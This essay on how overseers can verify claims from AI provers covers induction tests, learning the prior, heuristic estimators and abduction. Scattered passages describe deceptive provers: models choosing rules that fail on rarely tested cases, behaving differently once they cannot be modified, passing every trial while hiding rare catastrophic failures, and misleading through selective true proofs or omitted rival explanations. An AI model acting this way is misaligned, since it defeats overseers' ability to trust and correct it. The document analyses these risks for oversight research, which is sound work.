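These guarantees all assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the live ones, meaning that the same random process produces both. Suppose 1% of the county's bridges have a new design, and the repair rule is wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Its measured error is 1%. If the county rebuilds until half its bridges have the new design, the rule will be wrong half the time. More testing on the old mix wouldn't have helped, because 1% was the correct figure for that mix. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. A dishonest prover could exploit it by choosing a rule that fails only on cases the test rarely includes.

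Forecasts are especially hard to test. An overseer can score a model on questions from past years, but conditions may have changed since then, and the model may have read the answers in its training data. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the cases to be independent. A jump in interest rates could ruin forecasts of next year's house prices in 738 towns, so the overseer may learn little more from scoring all of them than from scoring one.

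Even if conditions stay the same, the answers sometimes come too late. To test a rule for predicting which new bridges will last 100 years, an overseer would have to wait a century. We already know which bridges from 1926 lasted, but their builders used different concrete. The overseer could instead test the rule's ten-year predictions, but would then have to assume that a rule that works over ten years also works over a hundred, which is another untested induction. The same problem limits any check based on a track record, including that of a source that offers no rule or reasons.

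Answers that are possible but hard to obtain are less of an obstacle if the overseer has two provers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where each true answer takes a laboratory experiment. The researcher picks random proteins, and each prover gives its figures for the true answers and the models' predictions. If the provers disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed value, which takes one experiment instead of hundreds, and then relies on the figures of whichever prover got it right.

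This method works if at least one prover is honest and accurate about every value. If both make occasional mistakes, the prover that wins the single check may be wrong about other values. The provers also need a way to get the answers, so the method can reduce the overseer's work on an experiment but can't show before 2040 whether a forecast for that year is correct.

### Learning the prior

Christiano has proposed a way to use data that no person could read to answer questions whose answers no one can yet check. The difficulty is that many patterns fit any set of data equally well, and training a neural network on the data will tend to produce some of them rather than others. This bias, which exists before training, is called a *prior*. In an example from Barnes, every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows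 a husky. This rule works for every photograph in the set but fails for a husky on grass. People would find it absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

Christiano's scheme, which he described in 2020 as "learning the prior" and others call imitative generalisation, aims to replace the network's prior with a human one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reviews it in detail. It has five steps:

1. A program proposes a background text, *Z*, such as a guide to dog breeds.
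2. People judge how plausible *Z* is before seeing the data.
3. People take *Z* as given and judge how likely it makes the known answer *y* for a past case *x*. They look at one case at a time.
4. The program searches for the text with the highest value of log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum covers all the past cases.
5. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions. A model learns to imitate their answers and handles the remaining questions.

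People can't judge billions of cases or candidate texts, so models trained to predict their judgements make most of the judgements in steps 2 and 3. These models only have to imitate people on cases like the ones they trained on. The people, guided by *Z*, generalize from the old data to the new questions.

Suppose people consider the breed guide 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. In step 4 this gives the guide a lead of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the snow rule made each label 99% likely and the guide made it only 90% likely, the snow rule would gain about 0.095 per photograph and overtake the guide after 73 photographs. With a large data set, then, the human prior matters only when choosing between texts that fit almost equally well, as the two dog rules do when every husky is on snow.

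One objection is that people are bad at judging how plausible a theory is in advance, which is partly why they need science. Christiano's supporters reply that people only need to compare texts and say whether a change makes *Z* more or less plausible, and that AI can help them. People can also adopt another prior if they come to trust it more than their own. The supporters also argue that science mostly works by collecting data and seeing which theories fit, which is what step 4 does.

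The length of *Z* is a more serious problem. To match a network trained on the same data, *Z* would have to contain roughly all the information the network learned, perhaps enough to fill a library. Christiano suggested that people could read it in pieces. A second model could produce whichever passage they needed, or two models could debate what *Z* implies about a question. This is plausible for steps 3 and 5, because someone identifying one dog needs only a few entries from the guide. But debates about a very long text could contain the kind of obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found.

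Step 2 is harder because it requires judging all of *Z* at once. If *Z* contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the statements are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. The judgment depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, and nobody can keep track of those relationships across a library.

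Judging small groups of statements and combining the results doesn't work in general, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. For the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", the probability that any given two are both true is 1/4, and the probability that all three are true is also 1/4. For "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3", the probability for each pair is again 1/4, but the three can't all be true, so someone who looked only at pairs couldn't distinguish the two sets.

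People also cannot easily divide *Z* into unrelated chapters. Geoffrey Irving imagines a model whose possible statements range from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red", with hundreds of slight rewordings and changes of subject in between. The two ends are unrelated, but each statement is almost equivalent to its neighbours, so there is no natural place to divide them.

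Christiano later moved away from the idea of a readable text produced by a second model. He came to think that *Z* would have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself, and Irving thought *Z* would probably end up being the network's weights. In that case people could judge *Z* only with good interpretability tools, so the scheme would depend on the success of a separate field of research. Barnes has said that no concrete version seems likely to work, although the general direction seems right.

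Even if the scheme works, the final model imitates people well only on average and could still give a disastrous answer once in 30,000 questions. Christiano accepts this but treats it as a separate problem. He replies that without such a scheme, overseers wouldn't know which answers were good even on average, so they would have no failures to look for. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real questions don't come from a fixed distribution. A model might track the date, or detect when people can no longer modify it, and change its behaviour then.

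### Written reasoning about hidden rules

Learning the prior depends on putting into words what can be learned from a set of data. Models can also do this in their written reasoning, but more reasoning does not always produce a better rule. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each game combined ordinary rules with invented ones. In chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In poker, five consecutive prime numbers might beat three of a kind.

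The models saw short records of play, typically 10 to 12 moves in chess, and had to state the rules. The chess tests used 225 different records. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true one three times, and the majority verdict counted. Four of the models answered directly, and four wrote out long reasoning first.

Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On the invented rules, the reasoning models did worse than the direct models in all four games. For one chess rule, direct models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, and their reasoning counterparts less than 25%.

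Jin and colleagues then read the reasoning behind the failures. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. This accounted for 526 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 chess errors, or 47%. In other cases, the models generalised from too few moves or invented a rule that nothing in the record supported. This analysis assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their answers, which may not be true.

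One explanation for the results is a simple model of how errors build up. Each step of reasoning multiplies the previous error by 1 − *γα* and adds some noise. Here *γ* is how strongly the step changes the model's belief, and *α*, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the real problem. If both are 0.5, a step cuts the error by 25%. If *α* is −0.5 instead, the error grows by 25%, and ten such steps multiply it by about nine. Even when the steps are useful on average, the noise eventually outweighs the gain, so there is a best length after which more reasoning does harm.

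The reasoning models did better when Jin and colleagues changed their instructions to include a fixed sequence of steps (list the pieces or cards, propose rules, test them on the record), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words. Accuracy on three of the invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then outperformed the direct ones in most games.

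The experiment is weak evidence that reasoning itself caused the harm, because it compared different models rather than the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Two of the reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters and a third was a "mini" version, so size may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the models tested. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much more capable.

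A long and orderly explanation can end in a false rule, but an overseer doesn't have to judge the explanation. Jin and colleagues graded the stated rules against the true ones and had no separate round of play to test them on. An overseer who doesn't know the true rule can instead collect more games and count how often the stated rule is wrong about them.

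## Heuristic inference from rules of thumb and default assumptions

People often use *heuristic inference* to support claims that can't be settled by counting a rule's mistakes on fresh cases, such as claims about infinitely many numbers or about disasters too rare to turn up in any test. They apply a rule that usually works, such as the county engineer's safety factor of two, or rely on a default assumption, which they hold until they find evidence against it. Suppose two cables hold up a footbridge, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of snapping in a given year, and the bridge falls only if both snap. An engineer who knows of no connection between the cables may assume by default that they snap independently, and multiply to get a one in a million chance that the bridge falls that year.

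The argument can fail even if every step is done correctly. If salt water is corroding both cables, they may well snap in the same year, and the true chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. A deduction would need an established premise that the cables fail independently, but the engineer had only found no reason to doubt it.

Heuristic inference also differs from intuition because the overseer can read the rule. An overseer who reads "treat the cables as independent" knows to ask what might affect both, but can't tell what to ask from the bridge inspector's unexplained verdict.

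### Finding an answer and supporting a belief

A driver with 30 towns to visit might always go next to the nearest unvisited one. Anyone can add up the length of the resulting route and decide whether it is short enough, whatever they think of this rule. But if the driver claims that no shorter route exists, because the rule usually works well, the overseer has only that argument by which to judge the claim.

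Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. A heuristic argument that treats fourth powers as if they were scattered at random predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Until 1988 an overseer could only have weighed this argument against Euler's opinion. Then Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

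95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

A computer can check this instantly, so nobody needs the heuristic argument any more.

### Pairs of primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate the number of pairs below one million from the prime number theorem, which implies that a number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*. If "*n* is prime" and "*n* + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln *n*)². Adding up this probability for every *n* below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

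*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the principle behind this estimate. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we should presume that they are independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. Further information can overturn this presumption.

More is known in this case. Any prime *n* above 2 is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then *n* + 2 is a multiple of 3. So *n* + 2 is not a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds for a random number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Multiplied together, all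 the factors come to about 1.32 and raise the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

The table applies the same reasoning to primes at other distances.

| Distance between the primes | Estimate presuming independence | Estimate corrected for divisibility | Pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,250 | 8,250 | 8,169 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 8,250 | 8,144 |
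| 6 | 6,250 | 16,500 | 16,386 |

For a distance of 1, the first estimate is wrong by a factor of thousands, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3. The argument for 6,250 is the same in every row, so a step check would pass all four rows or none. To find the mistake, the overseer has to think of divisibility, which is not part of the argument. A track-record check would also expose the mistake, since counting the pairs below 100 would be enough to show that something is wrong.

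Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in heuristic estimates. The first is chance. For example, the corrected estimate for the number of twin-prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is one or two, and the actual number is four, which is not very surprising. The second is the possibility that someone will notice a new connection, which the calculated probability leaves out. Presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it gives the same probability that there are infinitely many pairs of primes one apart, when the only such pair is 2 and 3. An overseer given a probability of 99.9% by a heuristic argument therefore still has to decide how likely it is that the argument has missed something.

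Some connections are much harder to spot than divisibility by 2. According to Fermat's last theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. For cubes, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about three with *a* and *b* up to a million. A search in that range finds none. This would happen about 5% of the time if the heuristic argument were right, so it is weak evidence against it. The presumption of independence fails because a formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

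A weak overseer would probably not find that formula, but could check it by multiplying out the brackets if an opposing debater pointed it out.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, want to make heuristic arguments as exact as formal proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and gives a verdict only if the proof is valid. A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a statement and any set of arguments, and always returns a probability that the statement is true. It would accept a set because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle whether the statement is true. It could also estimate quantities, such as the number of twin primes below some limit.

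Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when ten of its internal values are all 1. One argument shows that each value is 1 for half of all inputs. With no evidence that the values are related, the estimator should put the chance that the circuit outputs 1 at 1/1,024. If a second argument proves that two of the values almost always agree, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

A good estimator should have six properties:

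1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so the estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
3. Anyone with a proof that *X* is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
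6. If no argument connects *X* and *Y*, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their separate estimates.

Simple candidate rules for estimating a quantity fail even on small examples. One such rule takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. If all we know is that *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, then *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) each lie between 0 and 1. The rule estimates each product as 1/2, so the estimates total 2. But exactly one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the true total is 1.

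Another candidate estimator treats every gate in a circuit as independent of the others. On a three-input example, it gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. Christiano and colleagues designed a better method that tracks chosen correlations, but it often produces probability estimates below 0 or above 1. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

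A prover could manipulate even a perfect estimator by choosing which facts to prove. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by counting each unknown term as 0. Half the terms are +1, so the true sum is 0. A prover that proves the values of those fifty terms and omits the rest raises the estimate to 50, even though everything it proved is true. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. For well-supported estimates, such as the number of twin primes, they therefore ask for an argument that keeps the estimate from changing whatever else a prover adds. That would give an overseer something close to soundness, but only where such an argument exists and someone presents it.

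### Estimating without sampling

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if an estimator can predict that an argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

More recently, ARC has aimed to beat random sampling, a target that is easier to measure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's undated account on ARC's website, describes what the group calls the Matching Sampling Principle. Under this principle, for any type of network, some method should estimate the average output from the network's weights at least as well as sampling would, without running the network on sample inputs. The method only needs to do this on average over random networks of that type.

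The account illustrates the difference with the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 for the others. Suppose we want its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, but have only the values for 1 to 8, which are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and −1, a total of −2. Someone using induction assumes that the rest are similar and estimates the average as −2/8, or −0.25. ARC's approach treats the unseen values like fair coin tosses that cancel out, so the estimate is −2/2³⁰, which is almost 0 and much closer to the truth. This approach doesn't require unseen cases to resemble the seen ones, but it does assume that no hidden pattern connects them.

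The principle already works for one class of simple neural networks, wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports theory and experiments on a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's summary statistics from those of the layer before. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling.

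ARC hopes to use such methods to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Sampling works poorly for failures this rare, and a deceptive system might behave well in every trial. An estimate based on the system's weights would not require observing a failure.

But the systems that need oversight, unlike a network with random weights, have learned a great deal, so an estimate that treats their parts as unrelated could be as wrong as the forecast of 6,250 pairs of consecutive primes. ARC's answer is the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a structural reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as a further argument. ARC acknowledges on its website that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It also says that a network's structure could be impossible to find in the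 finished weights, so it plans to record the structure during training. The conjecture may be true but of little use to an overseer if nobody can find the missing argument in time.

### Expert conjectures and later proofs

Mathematicians and computer scientists held many beliefs on heuristic grounds before AI systems settled some of them in 2026.

A heuristic about the Liouville function supported the Riemann hypothesis. If the function's values behave like coin tosses, their sum up to *N* should usually be around √*N* in size. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum grows no faster than *N* to any power above 1/2. The proof that Lean's checkers accepted in November shows that the heuristic was right about this. The heuristic was also a better guide than counting cases. In 1919 George Pólya raised the possibility that the sum is never positive after *N* = 1. This is true for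 the first 906 million numbers, but a sum of fair coin tosses would eventually become positive, and the Liouville sum first does so at 906,150,257.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, defended such assumptions as reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had produced algorithms that barely improved on trying every possibility. This argument relies on the rule of thumb that if many able people search for something for decades without finding it, it probably isn't there.

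In October, OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. Those results are now unsupported, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

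Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing this hypothesis and two similar ones about two years earlier, and published them afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried to find faster algorithms, which he noted was not mathematical evidence. All three hypotheses turned out to be false, though a fourth conjecture he favoured, Unique Games, turned out to be true.

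The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that describes how many operations it takes to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. It must be at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Better methods had lowered the upper limit from 3 to about 2.371, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had attributed such opinions to "a sense of how the world should be". In November OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4.

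| What experts favoured | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved |
| Unique Games Conjecture: for many problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is infeasible | Proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to 0 takes about *n*² steps | Refuted: *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes about *n*³ steps | Refuted: *n*^2.9995 is enough |
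| The matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Refuted: it is 9/4 |

The experts were right in two of the six cases, which is little evidence of how often such beliefs are right. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%. The cases are also not independent, since three of the four failed beliefs were based on the lack of a better algorithm.

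The sample is also not random. One algorithm is enough to refute a claim that a problem is hard, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm, so false claims of hardness tend to be settled first. OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and nobody knows how often heuristic beliefs about the rest will prove correct. The score also depends on which examples are counted. In 2026, AI systems proved two more results that most specialists had expected. One is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the other is that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory. With these included, the expected answer was correct in four of eight cases.

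Some of the failures were also by very small margins. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% below *n*², before counting the new algorithm's extra overhead. An overseer who had planned a computation using the old belief would therefore have lost nothing.

Gasarch's rule of thumb is that a bound is more likely to be the best possible if it is a "pretty" number. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), he applied it to the exponent 2.25 a month before OpenAI proved that figure optimal. But the same post gives two pretty bounds that researchers have since improved, one for multiplying whole numbers and one for planning round trips. Anyone can apply this rule and see from its record that it deserves little weight.

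The list does show that a long, failed search by experts is weaker evidence than it seemed. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Nobody disproved it for ten years, until an AI did. The strength of "nobody has found one" as evidence depends on who has been looking, so an overseer should trust it less once a much stronger searcher is available.

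A fairer test of heuristic arguments would start from a list of conjectures fixed in advance. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on the presumption of independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. If they had published each argument, new proofs and counterexamples would add to a track record that an overseer could use.

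## Abduction, or inference to the best explanation

An abduction can be badly wrong if nobody has mentioned the true explanation, just as a heuristic estimate can be if nobody has noticed a connection. Suppose cracks appear near one end of the county's bridge. The engineer reads a model's argument that an overloaded lorry caused them, since this explains the cracks better than rusting steel would. If that is correct, the county can seal the cracks and reopen the road. But the river may have washed away the soil under that end, a possibility missing from the argument, and then the next lorry could bring the bridge down.

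### Suspecting and believing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes abduction in Peirce's older sense. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce thought new ideas enter science this way. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the inference starts. Frankfurt also rejected a reading on which abduction only selects which hypotheses are worth testing.

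Under Harman's 1965 definition of inference to the best explanation, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the conclusion is that the hypothesis is true. In *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, Elliott (2021) prefers Peter Lipton's later, more cautious definition, under which the explanation that would provide the deepest understanding, if true, is the one most likely to be true. That explanation may still be improbable, since it only has to be more likely than the alternatives.

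An overseer needs much less evidence to suspect that an explanation is true than to believe it. Either the overloaded lorry or the missing soil would explain the cracks, so the engineer has reason to investigate both. But the engineer needs to know which explanation is true before reopening the road.

### Four claims in one

The statement that a hypothesis is the best explanation combines four claims:

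1. The hypothesis accounts for the evidence.
2. It fits what people already know.
3. It beats the rivals on the list.
4. No better explanation is missing from the list.

The first three need only step checks. The engineer can ask whether an overloaded lorry would crack a deck in that place, whether such lorries use the road, and whether rust would have left stains. The fourth needs an omission check. (The list of evidence can have gaps too. If the model leaves out that the support has tilted, the lorry may account for everything it does mention.)

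Probabilities show how much the fourth claim matters. Each cause has a prior probability, how likely it was before anyone saw the cracks, and a likelihood, how probable such cracks would be if that cause were at work. Multiplying the two gives the cause's score, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives the cause's probability given the cracks. The table uses made-up figures and assumes only one cause is at work.

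| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Share if the list has two causes | Share if it has all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded lorry | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 80% | 30% |
| Rusting steel | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 20% | 7.5% |
| Soil washed away | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | – | 62.5% |

Adding the third cause reduces the lorry's probability from 80% to 30%, although the model's claims about the lorry were all correct. The lorry still has the highest likelihood of the three and is still four times as probable as rust.

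People can also get the first three checks wrong. They compare explanations by qualities such as simplicity and generality, which philosophers have struggled to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overrated the probability of simple explanations. In other studies, people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate the chance that it would happen. Added detail can also make an explanation sound better without making it more probable. "A 55-tonne timber lorry crossed on Tuesday night" can't be more probable than "an overloaded lorry crossed", because it would be false if any of its details were wrong.

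A sense of what makes a good explanation can still be useful. In experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, people let explanatory quality influence their probabilities in ways that departed from the standard rule for updating them. Douven later found that participants who gave explanatory quality more weight tended to be more accurate. But no prover had chosen the explanations to persuade them.

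### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that the fourth claim is a problem for inference to the best explanation in general. His argument runs as follows:

1. The inference selects the best of the hypotheses that people have actually proposed.
2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than not.
3. The best hypothesis in a set can be more likely true than not only if the truth is more likely than not to be in the set.
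4. Comparing the hypotheses in a set with each other gives no reason to think that the truth is among them.
5. So the comparison alone does not justify believing the winner, which may be the best of a bad lot.

Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, point out that van Fraassen's argument works even if the best possible explanation is generally true. People can choose only among explanations they have come up with, so they need a further premise, that the best possible explanation is among these, before they can believe the one they choose.

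In the bridge example, the two listed causes have a combined score of 0.015 out of 0.040, so the chance that the model's list contains the true cause is 37.5%. If it does, the lorry has an 80% chance of being that cause, which makes its overall probability 30%. The model's comparison of the lorry with rust supports only the 80% figure.

One reply is that anyone can make the list complete by adding "none of the above". Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, considers a house with a broken lock and missing valuables. "Nobody broke in" doesn't explain the lock or anything else, so the burglary wins automatically, as any other explanation would against its negation. The engineer also can't easily give "none of the above" a likelihood, because it makes no definite predictions. The engineer can only work out what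 prior and likelihood would change the verdict. If the unlisted causes have a combined prior of 3% and would produce such cracks 30% of the time, their score is 0.009, and the lorry's probability falls to 50%.

Lipton also argued that van Fraassen's position is inconsistent. Van Fraassen grants that scientists rank theories reliably, but Lipton argued that they could do this only if their background theories were largely true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, so scientists must be good at proposing true theories. Dellsén replies that "ranking reliably" could mean following the evidence or putting the truer theory first. Scientists can follow the evidence even if their background theories are false, and they have no direct way of telling which theory is truer. For example, geologists had good evidence for preferring fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory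 of continental drift until new ocean surveys in the 1950s and 1960s gave them evidence for drift.

Schupbach compares the bad lot to a false premise, which can spoil any argument, including a deduction. To show how the two differ, Dellsén adapts an example of van Fraassen's. Someone hears scratching in the wall, notices that the cheese has gone, and considers only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so both premises of the inference are true, but the conclusion is very improbable. True premises can't lead to an improbable conclusion in a valid deduction. An overseer who checked only the stated steps would find no mistake.

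Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave requires the best available explanation to also be satisfactory, but nobody has given a clear test of when an explanation is satisfactory. Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals, and Dellsén would adopt it only as a working hypothesis to guide further investigation. These weaker conclusions could help the engineer decide what to inspect first, but would not justify reopening the road. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only when people have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This addresses van Fraassen's objection, but the engineer would have to do most of the checking for omitted explanations before making the inference.

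### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Van Fraassen showed only that the truth might be missing from the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue that it usually is, at least for fundamental theories. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to the successful theories of their day.
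2. So present scientists are failing to think of alternatives to theirs.
3. So we should not believe our best present theories to the extent that they depend on eliminating alternatives.

The alternatives in question are serious theories that nobody had yet conceived, although the evidence of the time supported them equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's examples include the progression from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. The evidence for each theory also supported its successors.

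Philip Kitcher responds to worries about unknown rivals by saying "give us a rival explanation", and scientists will then consider whether it is serious. This is reasonable when many people are looking for rivals and would gain by publishing one. It would be poor advice for an overseer who learns of rivals only from the prover, since the prover could protect its explanation by withholding them.

Magnus makes a different objection, that the evidence available in 1785 did not support Newton's mechanics and special relativity equally. Special relativity would have fitted every observation, because nobody had measured anything moving fast enough to reveal the difference between the two theories, but it would have been far-fetched by the standards of the time. Magnus therefore rejects the argument as a case against science in general, but accepts it for particular theories when scientists have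 no good reason to think they have covered the serious possibilities.

The argument is weaker for familiar subjects. If a detective knows that one of five people in an isolated manor committed a murder, and clears four, the fifth is guilty. Engineers have studied cracked concrete for so long that the county engineer might find nearly all the usual causes in a handbook. An overseer judging an AI's new theory of matter has no such list, and is also less able to think of which explanations might be missing.

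### Searching through combinations

Even if an overseer has a complete list of causes, the best explanation may combine several of them. In 1991 Tom Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that accounts for all the data is NP-hard in general. No method can therefore be fast on every such problem unless P = NP, which would make every problem with quickly checkable answers quick to solve. Three things make these problems hard: hypotheses that exclude each other, hypotheses that cancel each other's effects, and the requirement that the answer be the most plausible one.

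Bylander and colleagues also found a restricted class of easy problems. In these, the causes don't exclude or cancel one another, and they have a strict order of plausibility. A solver can start with all the causes and go through them from least to most plausible, dropping each one if the remaining causes explain just as much without it.

Confirming that an explanation is the best can take far more work than confirming that it fits. Suppose a model's output attributes a long list of defects to ten of 40 possible causes, and includes the claim that no smaller number would account for them all. An engineer can check that the ten are enough by finding a cause among them for each defect. The obvious way to check that nine would never be enough is to try all of the roughly 273 million sets of nine. Cleverer methods can skip many of these sets, but no known method is fast in every case.

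If nine causes were enough, a second AI could prove it by naming them, but the model has no equally simple way to prove that nine are too few. The engineer could therefore verify an objection much more easily than the original claim. This difficulty mostly affects problems with several causes. If only one of the 40 is responsible, the engineer has just 40 explanations to compare.

When logical rules link causes to effects, even checking that an explanation fits can be hard, because the evidence has to follow in every situation the rules allow. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* classifies these problems by the kind of rule involved. If P ≠ NP, the only easy problems are those in which each rule fixes a single fact or requires two facts always to agree or always to differ. The hardest problems require deciding whether at least one explanation survives every possible counterexample.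 These are worst-case results, so many practical diagnoses may be much easier.

### What a stronger prover changes

A more capable model can identify more possible causes, so if it is honest, its list is more likely to include the true one. But a dishonest model can use the same ability to mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out any cause that would explain the evidence better than the one it is promoting.

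How much an overseer can learn from hearing of no rivals depends on the search. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, derives a formula for this from Bayes' theorem. Let *a* be the probability, before the search, that no serious rival exists. Let *f* be the probability that the search would find a rival if there were one. If the search finds none, the probability that none exists becomes

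1 / (1 + (1 − *f*)(1/*a* − 1)).

Suppose *a* is 20% and a search finds no rival. The probability rises to 33% if the search had a 50% chance of finding any rival that existed, to 71% if the chance was 90%, and to 96% if it was 99%.

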